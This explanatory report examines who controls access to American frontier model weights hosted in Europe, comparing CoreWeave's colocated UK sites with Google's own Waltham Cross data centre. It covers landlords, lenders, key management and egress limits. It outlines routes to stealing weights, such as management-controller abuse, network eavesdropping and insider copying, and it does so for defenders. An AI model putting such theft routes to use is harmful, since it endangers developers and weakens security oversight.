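# Who controls access to American frontier AI hosted in Europe outside the Stargate projects

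## What does it mean to control access to a model hosted in another country?

Controlling access to an AI model means having the practical or legal power to decide who may use it, copy it or switch it off. Often no single party has all of that power. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build several of the frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time. People in Europe use these models every day, in some cases through computers in Europe. When a model runs on one of those computers, a second company may own the chips, a third may secure the building, and more than one government may claim legal authority over each company involved.

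This comparison excludes the best-known plans for hosting American models in Europe, which belong to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced a plan to run OpenAI's models in Britain on chips rented from the British company Nscale. OpenAI paused the plan in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* Stargate Norway was a similar plan for Narvik, in the Arctic, but OpenAI never finalised an agreement with Nscale there and Microsoft took the capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

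### What the serving machines hold

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, treats weights as a discrete digital object that a company can gather on secured servers. Research know-how is harder to contain because it sits in code, documents and people's heads.

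Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. An earlier report on model weights, by RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For running a finished model, it uses an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks they might infer it from the weights. The developer can then neither restrict nor monitor what they do with the model. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

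Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and it requires the model's weights to be at the site where the model runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual sequence. When the service starts, the server moves the weights from its main memory into the memory of the AI chips. They stay there for as long as the service runs, and the chips read them again at every step of every answer. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the software splits it across a group of chips that together hold a full copy, and a busy site may run many such groups. Serving a model from Frankfurt therefore means putting its weights in Frankfurt. If a European customer sends requests to a server in Virginia instead, the weights stay in Virginia and the model is not hosted in Europe.

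How much this matters depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and sells only access, which lets customers send text in and get text back. Each additional site that hosts the model is another place from which the weights could leak. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. RAND left such models out of its study because there is no value in securing particular copies after publication. The host of an open-weight model therefore has no American developer's secret to guard, but it still has to protect customers' documents and perhaps a version that a customer has trained further on its own records.

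### Why the network matters as much as the door

Developers of closed models generally do not publish their size. RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes, so a round figure will do. Take a model with a trillion weights (engineers also say parameters) and store each in one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

A network line that carries 400 gigabits per second could in principle move that in

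8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) = 20 seconds.

A real transfer would take longer, because the disks must keep up and other traffic shares the line. Storing the model at two bytes per parameter would double the time. An ordinary line of one gigabit per second would still need only 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours, to move one terabyte. Physical security also matters, because one terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, but a person with the right login can copy the model without entering the building.

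RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice and stop. That holds where someone monitors outgoing traffic or caps how much data can leave. Security researchers call such a cap egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. A low cap is practical because text takes up little data. If a site sends out 10,000 words a second at six bytes a word, it sends 60 kilobytes a second, and a terabyte would take about 193 days to leave at that rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits. The protection depends on who controls the limit, however, since whoever administers the network may be able to raise it.

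A thief does not need the developer's password either. In the arrangement that Jain and colleagues describe, the developer runs the serving software while the cloud company keeps the hardware and the network around it. They say an outsider might read the weights from another customer's machine on the same network, from another customer's chip on the same high-speed connection, or through a probe that somebody in the room attaches to the server. In one earlier attack that they cite, an observer rebuilt a neural network without loss just by listening to the traffic between a server and its AI chip. As a defence, they propose scrambling the layout of the weights in memory, but they acknowledge that this gives no protection against somebody who has taken over the serving machine's operating system or the layer of software beneath it. In many data centres, the cloud company's administrators run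 that lower layer.

### The chain of parties

Five roles are involved in controlling access to a hosted model. The property owner has the land and the building. The facility operator runs the power, cooling and door security, and may also own the building. The chip owner has title to the processors. The cloud operator administers the machines and rents out their computing power. The model developer trained the model and decides where its weights may go.

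Imagine an American developer, Alder, that serves a closed model from a data centre outside Lyon. Here are two ways it might do so.

| Role | Alder does everything | Five companies share the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Alder | A pension fund |
| Facility operator | Alder | A data-centre company |
| Chip owner | Alder | A leasing company |
| Cloud operator | Alder | A company that rents out AI computing |
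| Model developer | Alder | Alder |

A customer in Lyon who types a question would not notice whether Alder fills every role or five companies share them. If Alder fills every role, an outsider has to get past Alder's guards and administrators, and Alder is responsible for both. If five companies share the roles, the pension fund may never send anyone inside, but its lease probably gives it some right of entry. The data-centre company's technicians walk past the racks every day but have no logins. The leasing company owns the chips but normally has neither a badge nor a password. The cloud operator's staff have the logins. Alder is a tenant, meaning a customer that runs its own software on rented machines or in rented space, and it depends on people it did not hire.

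Arrangements in between are common. In colocation, a company rents space, power and cooling for its own machines in another company's data centre. A hyperscaler is one of the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A neocloud is a younger company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as Nscale or the American company CoreWeave. A neocloud may own its chips but keep them in someone else's building. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026), counts chips in third-party data centres among the risks that lenders to neoclouds have to consider. It also expects those lenders to insist on "step-in" rights, which would let them take over a contract, and so join the chain of control, if the operator gets into trouble.

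If OpenAI's weights are hosted at the Narvik data centre in Norway, for example, at least four organisations will have some connection to them. Nscale owns the data centre. A joint venture between Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft manages the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Microsoft rents the chips, and OpenAI told ITPro that it would work with Microsoft to get computing power in Norway.

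### Four questions for every site

Company names alone do not show who could copy a model or turn it off. Four questions come closer.

1. *Who can enter the room?* Guards and maintenance technicians can, and so perhaps can the landlord. A person beside the rack can remove a drive, attach a probe or cut the power.
2. *Who can administer the machines?* Administrators can start and stop servers, change the network and in many set-ups look beneath the tenant's software. They may work from another continent.
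3. *Who holds the keys?* A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, so that a stolen drive is useless without the key. To run the model, though, somebody has to release the key to the server, and the weights then lie in the chips' memory in a form the chips can use. Confidential computing, a kind of hardware protection meant to keep the machine's own operator out at that stage, is an attempt to close this gap.
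4. *Whom can a government legally order to act?* The order might demand a copy of the weights, or access to customers' data, or that the service stop.

Custody is practical control over the weights, and it consists of control over the room, the machines and the keys. Legal power is separate, but it takes effect through whoever has custody. A court could order the data-centre company in Lyon to surrender Alder's model, but the company might have only encrypted drives to hand over. If ordered to cut the power, it could do so within minutes.

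A government can also cut off access to a model by ordering its developer, rather than the data centre operator, to suspend it. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. European customers therefore lost access regardless of where the servers were. The government lifted the restriction on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

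The word "sovereign" is therefore of little help. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UK used it for British computing capacity that would run American models, in particular for uses "where jurisdiction matters". British ministers championed another Nscale project, at Loughton in Essex, as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre, according to Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's UK AI data centre project*. Microsoft was to be the anchor tenant but has since withdrawn. In both cases the word fits the location and the nationality of the company renting out the chips, but it does not show who would have had the administrators' logins or the keys, or which governments could have given orders to the American companies involved.

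"Data stays in the country" is a more precise promise, but it usually covers only the customer's questions, documents and answers. Such a promise does not cover the model's weights, which the developer sends into the host country. Even for the customer's files, an administrator abroad may be able to read a disk that never moves. Clifford Chance distinguishes European regulators' concern about where data should reside from their concern about who can access them, particularly when the technology provider has its headquarters elsewhere.

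### Grades of evidence

Data-centre companies publish much more about power capacity than about logins and keys, so the evidence for claims about a site varies in strength. Some facts are *stated by the company*, which is good evidence of ownership and signed contracts but weaker evidence of what will happen. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gave a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik by the end of 2026. The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says* later reported that Nscale's flagship site in Norway had fallen six months behind schedule, with only 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running.

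That last figure has a different grade, *reported by the press*, and press reports can conflict. Bloomberg wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI had not concluded an agreement with Nscale at Narvik. In September, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) called OpenAI a customer of the site. Both can be right if "customer" can include a company that uses the site through Microsoft, but a reader who saw only the later article would get the chain of contracts wrong.

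Other figures are *estimated from outside*. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how its staff measure chillers and cooling towers on satellite images to estimate how much power a site can use, then check the result against permits and company disclosures. Total power is typically about 1.3 times what the computing equipment draws, so a 130-megawatt site has roughly 100 megawatts for its machines. They then use the type of chip to estimate computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. The method is a good check on exaggerated claims about size, but satellite images don't show whose model weights are on the chips.

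The remaining grade is *unknown*, which is common for custody. It applies where no one, including the companies, has published an answer, and it is not evidence either way. A contract for computing power shows that a model could run at a site, but confirming that it does takes a statement or report about the model itself. A developer that rents capacity may be using the chips for training or research rather than to run its best model, or may not have moved in yet.

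## Who controls access at CoreWeave's UK data centres?

CoreWeave, an American neocloud, keeps its UK machines in other companies' buildings. It has two working sites, at Crawley in Sussex and in London's Docklands, and a third is coming in Lanarkshire, Scotland. At each site, the landlord controls the doors and electricity and CoreWeave controls the machines, so CoreWeave is much better placed than the landlord to copy a model. It is less clear whether there is an American frontier model to copy, because CoreWeave has not named a customer or model at any of the sites in its announcements.

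CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and listed on the American Nasdaq exchange in March 2025. The Dutch technology site Techzine reported that Nvidia, which makes CoreWeave's AI chips, invested $2 billion in the company in early 2026. By the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had 51 data centres worldwide and more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in use, so the British sites are a small part of a mostly American business.

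### The three sites

The machines at Crawley went live in October 2024 and those in Docklands in December, according to CoreWeave (2025). Both sites opened with Nvidia H200 chips, linked by a fast network called InfiniBand so that chips in different servers can work on one model.

Digital Realty is the landlord at Crawley, where it has two buildings with a combined 24 megawatts, Data Center Dynamics reported. CoreWeave's share isn't public. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so CoreWeave could run at most about 19,000 of these chips there if it had all 24 megawatts. In Docklands, Global Switch had two buildings when CoreWeave moved in and was planning a third building with 40 megawatts. Neither company said which building CoreWeave uses.

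Both sites may have newer chips by now. In September 2025 CoreWeave announced another £1.5 billion of British investment, including Nvidia's more recent GB300 and RTX PRO chips for unnamed UK facilities, according to BeBeez's *CoreWeave plans £1.5bn UK AI data center investment* (2025). In the same announcement, CoreWeave introduced the Scottish site, a data centre belonging to DataVita where it plans to install Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra chips.

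The Scottish plan has grown since then. In January 2026 the British government made the area around DataVita's site an "AI Growth Zone", a district it promotes for AI data centres. In August DataVita borrowed about £300 million to expand its DV1 building and construct another, DV3. CoreWeave has leased the full capacity of both for 15 years, according to the Scottish National Investment Bank, one of the lenders.

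DataVita's managing director said in August that the first of the two would be complete by the end of 2026. The UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, published on 18 August, described the zone as on track to be among the first of its kind "to see cutting-edge chips installed", which implies that CoreWeave's chips were not yet in place.

The wider development's electricity supply is in dispute. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation found a Scottish data-centre project had misrepresented its plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site. The £8.2bn figure matches the private investment the government announced for Lanarkshire. A large reactor produces roughly 1,000 megawatts, while DV1 supports up to 40, so the dispute appears to be about the much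 bigger campus DataVita wants to build later. It may not affect the two buildings CoreWeave has leased.

| | Crawley | London Docklands | Lanarkshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Digital Realty | Global Switch | DataVita |
| Who owns the landlord | Shareholders of a listed American company | Jiangsu Shagang, a Chinese steel group, at the last public statement | Not named by the government or the lenders |
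| First chips announced | H200 | H200 | Grace Blackwell Ultra |
| Status | Live since October 2024 | Live since December 2024 | Building work under way in August 2026 |
| American frontier model named by CoreWeave | None | None | None |

### Who owns the landlords?

Digital Realty is an American property company whose shares trade in New York. At Crawley, then, an American landlord houses an American tenant.

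DataVita's ownership is harder to establish. The Scottish National Investment Bank calls it Scotland's largest "independent" data-centre operator, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* calls it "home-grown". Both descriptions suggest that it is a Scottish company outside the big international groups, but neither names a shareholder.

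Global Switch has had Chinese owners for years. The Reuben Brothers began selling the company in 2016 to Chinese investors backed by Jiangsu Shagang, a steel group. In 2019 they sold their last 24 per cent for £1.8 billion, Data Center Dynamics reported. That sale raised Shagang's own stake to 49.9 per cent and gave Chinese investors full ownership of Global Switch.

Shagang has wanted to sell since early 2021. In April 2025 Data Center Dynamics relayed a Reuters report that SC Capital Partners, a property investor in Singapore, might bid $4–5 billion. The American private equity firm Warburg Pincus later joined the effort. By then the possible price had risen to $6–7 billion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by BeBeez.

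There is no sign that the sale went through. Global Switch's *Change to Board of Directors* (2025) announced in February 2025 that Shagang's chairman, Shen Bin, had joined the board, and it identified him as the company's "ultimate controlling party" because he controls Shagang. A year later, Global Switch (2026) announced that its finance chief was retiring and that its strategy would stay the same, but did not mention a new owner. A sale of that size would normally make news, so Shagang very probably still controlled the Docklands landlord in early 2026. The evidence for the rest of the year is thinner. The obvious place to check is the company's 2025 annual report, due in March 2026, since company accounts normally name the controlling party.

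Shareholders such as Shen Bin have no direct access to the Docklands building or to the servers holding a developer's weights. Shen Bin's influence runs through the board to the managers, and from them to the guards and technicians. In principle, an owner could use that chain to get someone into the building or have the power cut, but not to log in to CoreWeave's servers, because Global Switch's staff have no accounts on them. The owner could also change while the servers stay in place. If the Warburg Pincus group bought Global Switch, CoreWeave would have a partly American landlord.

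### What can the landlord's staff reach?

CoreWeave has not published its contracts with the three landlords, but colocation arrangements are generally similar. The landlord manages the fence, guards, badge system and cameras, and supplies electricity and cooling to the tenant's area. It also decides who may enter the building, usually from a list that the tenant supplies, and escorts visitors who aren't on it.

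The tenant's servers stand in a locked cage or a separate hall inside the data centre. As the tenant, CoreWeave would own or lease the servers, run the network between them and decide who can enter the cage or hall. The landlord normally keeps emergency access so it can respond to a fire or a coolant leak before the tenant's staff arrive.

Tenants also often pay for a service called remote hands, in which the landlord's technician plugs in a cable, replaces a failed drive or presses a power button for an engineer elsewhere. This saves the engineer a journey, but it puts somebody who doesn't work for CoreWeave in front of an open server. Cameras, a second person in the room and an inventory of drives make it harder to tamper with the server unnoticed.

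The number of outsiders in the building also differs between sites. Global Switch describes its buildings as "multi-customer" data centres, so other tenants' staff and contractors presumably have badges for the same entrance in Docklands. In Lanarkshire, CoreWeave has leased all the capacity in DV1 and DV3, which should mean fewer outsiders near its machines. DataVita also runs its own cloud service, whose customers include central government, local authorities and universities. The lenders' announcement does not explain where those customers' machines will be once CoreWeave has taken over DV1.

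The buildings will be in Scotland and a company based there will guard them, but an American company will lease every megawatt and administer the AI servers. This division of roles helps in judging the Scottish National Investment Bank's claim that the project will strengthen "sovereign" AI capability. DataVita's managing director similarly said that Britain needs AI capability "built here and run here".

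### What can CoreWeave's staff reach?

Alder, the imaginary developer from the Lyon example, shows where CoreWeave comes in. Suppose Alder rents one server in Docklands to run a model with one terabyte of weights. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has

8 × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes,

which is enough for the weights and leaves a little working space. The weights then go through three steps.

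1. Alder encrypts the file in the United States and sends it to London. Anyone who taps the line gets scrambled data.
2. The encrypted file waits on CoreWeave's storage. If only Alder has the key, CoreWeave's staff can copy or delete the file but can't read it. If Alder lets CoreWeave's storage system manage the key, as cloud customers often do for convenience, CoreWeave can decrypt the file too.
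3. When the service starts, Alder's key server sends the key to the machine in Docklands, which decrypts the file and loads the weights onto its eight chips. From this point, whoever fully controls the machine can in principle read the weights.

Alder's choice of who holds the key therefore gives good protection at the second step but much less at the third, where confidential computing might help if both companies set it up.

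On an ordinary cloud server, the cloud company runs a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customers' systems that divides the server among them. CoreWeave mainly rents out whole servers without that layer, an arrangement called bare metal. Alder would install its own software directly on the server and share its chips with nobody. This removes one place from which CoreWeave's staff or another customer might see what Alder is running.

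It doesn't shut CoreWeave out, however. These servers each contain a small separate computer, the management controller, which lets the operator restart the machine, update its built-in software or start it from a different disk, even from another country. CoreWeave needs some of this access to repair broken servers and to wipe them between customers. Someone who abused it could restart Alder's server with altered software and wait for Alder to send the key. Alder could defend itself against this by having its key server refuse any machine that can't prove which software it is running.

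A data centre operator separates customers largely through the network. It typically divides the InfiniBand network into partitions, and a server in one partition can't exchange data with a server in another. It does the same on the ordinary network that carries requests and answers. If CoreWeave sets the partitions correctly, another tenant in Docklands can't read Alder's weights over the InfiniBand network, one of the routes Jain and colleagues warn about. If an administrator makes a mistake or acts in bad faith, that protection fails. CoreWeave also runs the network beyond the server, so Alder would depend on CoreWeave for any egress limit there.

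In its announcements about its UK sites, CoreWeave doesn't say how many of its employees have this kind of access, which countries they work from, or whether any customer there keeps its own keys. These details matter more to a developer than the landlord's nationality, because a CoreWeave administrator could reach the weights remotely.

### What could lenders take?

The best-documented loans connected with CoreWeave's UK sites are loans to a landlord. Three banks, ING, ABN AMRO and Santander, are lending DataVita £252.5 million for the Scottish buildings. The National Wealth Fund, a state body that encourages private investment, guarantees 80 per cent of that:

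0.8 × £252.5 million = £202 million.

The Scottish National Investment Bank has committed £35 million and Siemens Financial Services is providing most or all of the remainder, both without a guarantee. The lenders depend heavily on rent from CoreWeave, which has leased all the capacity. If DataVita failed to repay them, they might gain a say in who runs the buildings, and therefore in who guards them. Nothing in the announcements indicates that they have any claim on the chips inside.

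CoreWeave's own lenders could have a more direct claim on the machines. Since 2023 the company has borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips. Typically, a subsidiary owns the chips and holds the contract with the customer who uses them, and the lenders take security over both. If the subsidiary stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips or take over the subsidiary. CoreWeave's announcements about Crawley, Docklands and Lanarkshire don't say whether it has pledged the chips there.

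Repossessing a chip would not give a lender the model. The memory on an H200 loses its contents when the power goes off, and data on an encrypted storage drive could not be read without the key.

The greater risk is that lenders keep the machines running. A working cluster with a paying customer is worth more than used chips, so lenders might bring in another company to operate it. That company would inherit CoreWeave's administrative access while the customer's model was still loaded. A developer can prepare by insisting on notice and the right to remove its weights before any handover. CoreWeave and its customers have not published the terms that would show whether they agreed to these protections in Britain.

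### Rented space and the backbone

CoreWeave also rents space on the continent. Data Center Dynamics listed EdgeConneX as CoreWeave's host in Spain and EcoDataCenter as its host in Sweden. For Norway, the news site relied on a job advertisement that pointed to Kristiansand, where Bulk has a campus. In June 2026 CoreWeave announced a colocation agreement with Conapto for two campuses in Stockholm, one of which already had capacity online. In October it added an atNorth data centre in Copenhagen, where most of a planned 22.5 megawatts was running. That brought CoreWeave to nine European data centres across the United Kingdom, Spain, Sweden, Norway and Denmark. CoreWeave is the tenant wherever it has named a host in Europe, so the landlord usually controls the doors there and CoreWeave controls the machines.

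CoreWeave also runs a private network, which it calls its backbone, between its sites in North America and Europe. It plans to extend the network to the Middle East and Asia from late 2026. Each connection point has several 400-gigabit-per-second lines, and one line could in principle carry a terabyte in 20 seconds. A developer already running a model on CoreWeave's American machines could therefore copy it to Crawley within minutes, if it had servers waiting there, and remove the copy just as fast.

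The backbone encrypts its traffic with MACsec, a standard that protects data on the link between two pieces of network equipment. The equipment at the far end decrypts the data to route it, then encrypts it again for the next link. Someone who taps a cable under a street or on the seabed therefore learns very little. However, CoreWeave runs the equipment at the ends, so MACsec does not hide the data from CoreWeave. To do that, Alder would have to encrypt the weights itself before they left its own machines, as in the first step above.

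### Do American frontier models run there?

The main reason to think so is CoreWeave's customer list. In its October 2026 announcement, CoreWeave described itself as "Trusted by 9 of the 10 leading foundation model providers". Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those OpenAI and Anthropic make. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, has named four foundation model providers as customers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

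The claim is weak evidence about Britain. It covers CoreWeave's whole business and gives no locations, so all nine developers could be large customers without using a server in Britain. Even if CoreWeave had all 24 megawatts at Crawley, that would be only 1.6 per cent of the 1.5 gigawatts it had in use worldwide in mid-2026. The claim also doesn't separate companies that train models on CoreWeave's chips from companies that serve finished models to the public.

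Where a contract's location is public, it is in the United States. In April 2026, Anthropic signed a multi-year agreement with CoreWeave to help it build and deploy its Claude models. According to Techzine, the deal covers several generations of Nvidia chips in American data centres. It is not evidence of an arrangement in Britain, though Anthropic could have a separate one there.

Outside observers struggle to identify CoreWeave's users even in the United States. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* covers a CoreWeave site in Georgia with 28 megawatts for computing equipment and an estimated 32,000 H100-equivalents. It lists OpenAI as the user but marks that as "speculative". Epoch AI's satellite method would be even less informative at Docklands, where CoreWeave's servers share a campus with other companies' machines, because cooling equipment on a shared roof doesn't show which tenant's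 chips it is cooling.

The announcements contain a few weak hints about who uses the sites. When the Docklands site opened, Global Switch's chief executive spoke of growing demand "from customers in the UK", which fits British companies at least as well as American AI developers. The June announcement about Stockholm mentioned demand from AI labs but named none. The only models it named were two versions of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to advertise how fast CoreWeave runs them. Both are open-weight, so they are no evidence that CoreWeave hosts a closed American model in Europe.

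The hardware at Crawley and in Docklands could have run a closed American model since the day each site opened, because eight H200s can hold a one-terabyte model. The public evidence shows only that this is possible. A developer could settle the question by listing where it runs its models and naming the cloud company at each location. CoreWeave could settle it by naming a UK customer and saying what that customer runs.

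## Who controls access at Google's Waltham Cross data centre?

Google built, owns and runs the Waltham Cross data centre in Hertfordshire. It also designs its own AI chips and trains the Gemini models. Gemini probably runs at Waltham Cross, but Google hasn't confirmed this. The company promises to process requests to some Gemini models in Britain but doesn't say in which building. If Gemini does run at Waltham Cross, its weights stay under Google's control, whereas a developer using CoreWeave at Crawley depends on both CoreWeave and a landlord.

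### Who owns the site and who works there?

Rachel Reeves, Britain's finance minister, opened the data centre on 16 September 2025. Google (2025) presented it as a way to meet demand for Google Cloud, Workspace, Search and Maps. The announcement also promised £5 billion of investment in Britain over two years, but that sum includes research and engineering, some of it at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google's *Our $1 billion investment in a new UK data centre* indicates a much smaller budget for the site itself.

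*Google Cloud Highlights the ROI of Agentic Workloads During UK Summit* (Valle, 2026), published in June 2026, is probably mistaken in saying that the data centre would open later that year. Maureen Costello, who runs Google Cloud's British business, gave September 2025 as the launch date in *From AI potential to agentic reality* (Costello, 2026), her account of the same summit. Satellite images from September 2025 also show a finished building with cars in the car park.

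Google bought the 33-acre site in 2020, according to ITPro's *Google opens doors on UK data center ahead of Trump visit*, and a spokesperson confirmed the purchase to Data Center Dynamics. Neither report names the Google subsidiary on the deeds, though anyone can buy a copy of the title register from HM Land Registry.

Which outsiders have passes is harder to establish. More than 250 companies helped to build the data centre, but Google hasn't named the contractors, if any, that now guard it or maintain its cooling and power. Google's page about the site gives no access rules. The only supplier it lists is Shell, which doesn't need to enter the machine halls to manage Google's clean electricity in Britain and store the surplus in batteries.

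### How much computing power is there?

Epoch AI's *Google Waltham Cross* estimates that the site has 88 megawatts for computing equipment and computing capacity equivalent to 124,000 H100s. That is almost four times its estimate for CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $3.3 billion, compared with Google's figure of $1 billion. The two figures may cover different things, because AI chips can cost more than the building that houses them.

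Epoch AI used its usual method of satellite images and cooling equipment, and it also cites planning documents from the local council, Broxbourne. The earliest images show the land being cleared in January 2024, and a sharper image from April 2026 shows no change since the data centre opened.

For the type of chip, Epoch AI settled on the TPU v6e, one of Google's own AI processors. Google rates each v6e at about 1.84 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI's total for the site is 2.45 × 10²⁰, so the estimate implies

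2.45 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.84 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 133,000 chips.

Satellite images can't confirm the estimate of 124,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the 88 megawatts is right, the real capacity could be far from that number if Google installed a different chip than the estimate assumes, or uses much of the electricity for ordinary servers that run Maps and Workspace.

The estimated 133,000 chips could hold roughly 2,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, at 64 chips per copy. Each v6e has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 64 of them have about two terabytes, enough for the model and plenty of working space. A thief would need to steal only one of these copies to have the whole model.

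Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a user of the Waltham Cross site but marks the listing "speculative", as it did for OpenAI at the Dalton site. Google's announcement included DeepMind in the £5 billion programme, but that is not evidence that DeepMind's researchers use the Waltham Cross data centre.

### What changes when one company does everything?

Waltham Cross is close to the first version of the Alder example, in which the developer fills every role. Costello describes Google Cloud as the only provider with "the full integrated stack", meaning its own chips, models and infrastructure.

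This arrangement removes several of the risks at CoreWeave's sites, because there is no landlord who could let a stranger into the building and no neocloud administrator who could restart the server with altered software. Google, which would lose the most from a leak, can also set the egress limit, which caps how much data can leave. It gives up some of this control when it installs Gemini on a customer's premises.

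Sole control also creates risks. When Alder rents servers from CoreWeave, it can keep the key while CoreWeave keeps the machine, so a dishonest employee at either company would need something from the other to get the weights. Google holds both at Waltham Cross, so it has to create that separation between its own teams, and its senior managers could in principle remove it. A flaw in a security system that Google uses everywhere could also expose the weights at all its sites at once. A government that wanted the weights would need to give orders to only one company.

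### How does Google guard its own weights?

Google has published several papers on how it protects its data centres and internal systems. They cover its operations in general, so they are good evidence of company policy but weaker evidence of what happens at Waltham Cross.

A technician at Waltham Cross who wanted to steal a Gemini model would have to get past a fence, guards and cameras, then a badge reader and a biometric check. Google allows few of its employees onto the machine floor. Once there, the technician would need a current, time-limited task to open a machine's enclosure, and Google's systems are meant to raise an alert if somebody opens one without a reason. The data on any drive the technician removed would be encrypted, and the technician wouldn't have the key.

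He might try to tamper with a server instead. Google fits its servers with a security chip called Titan, which checks at start-up that the lowest layer of software carries Google's signature. Titan also gives each server an identity that other machines can verify. A server that fails the check shouldn't receive the credentials it needs to connect to Google's other systems, including those that hold encryption keys. Alder would want the same proof from CoreWeave's servers in Docklands, but Google can build it in because it designs the hardware.

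An engineer with a login is a more serious threat than the technician. Google assigns programs to servers through an internal system called Borg, and a check called Binary Authorization for Borg can block any program that didn't come from reviewed code. To run a program that copies the weights, the engineer would have to persuade a colleague to approve it or hide the copying in code that looked harmless. The team responsible for each service sets that service's policy, so the strength of this protection varies.

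Administrators who work on live systems face similar restrictions. Google wants them to make changes through automated tools that check and record each action, and it requires a second person to approve some sensitive ones. An emergency route for outages leaves a record that others can review. The papers don't give the number of employees who can read Gemini's raw weights, or the countries they work from.

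Google's controls haven't stopped every insider. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. According to the indictment, he copied the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at an American office to make it look as though he was there. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files were not model weights, which would be too large to copy into a notes application, but the case shows that an employee can take a lot of confidential material when his job already lets him read it.

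### What has Google promised about securing weights?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is its policy for models that could cause severe harm. It defines "critical capability levels", such as the point at which a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The September 2025 version recommends how well a developer should protect a model's weights at these thresholds, using the five-level security scale from RAND's 2024 report on the subject.

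RAND's level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. Level 3 should hold against criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 against routine operations by the most capable states. The framework recommends level 2 for its thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 once a model could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 once a model could automate that research.

These levels would have to apply at every site with a copy of the model, because a thief could choose the weakest site. If Waltham Cross hosted a model that called for level 4, its guards, servers and administrators would all have to meet that standard. The levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and according to the framework, one developer's security does much less good if others with similar models don't match it. The framework doesn't report on individual data centres, so it doesn't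 show how secure Waltham Cross is today.

### Which Gemini models run in Britain?

Google sells processing located in Britain through its London cloud region, europe-west2. A region is a group of data centres that customers choose as a single location. When the London region opened in July 2017, all three of its zones were in a colocation facility, according to Computer Weekly. Data Center Dynamics also described Google's British cloud zones as leased space.

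The dates show that Google didn't need Waltham Cross to run Gemini in Britain:

| Model | Google announced UK processing | Was Waltham Cross open? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | October 2024 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2025 | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | June 2026 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | October 2026 | Yes |

Google's *Data residency for machine learning processing to be made available* promised the first of these services for the following month, ten months before Reeves opened the new site. The 2.5 Flash announcement, covered in ITPro's *Google Cloud announces new data residency flexibility for UK firms*, also came before the opening. Google must have used other British buildings at first, and it may still do so.

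Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, came closest to connecting the new site with Gemini. He told TechRadar that Google was expanding with a large new data centre and that "we host these solutions and models here in the UK". This places the models in the UK, but not necessarily at Waltham Cross. Data Centre Magazine's *How Google Cloud is Accelerating its UK Data Centre Strategy* and Costello's post also mention both Waltham Cross and processing in the UK, without saying that the site does that processing.

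The services Google named at the opening, including Search and Workspace, are better evidence. Both have features that use Gemini, so a large site with AI chips that supports them probably runs some version of Gemini. Google hasn't said which version, or whether those features run at Waltham Cross.

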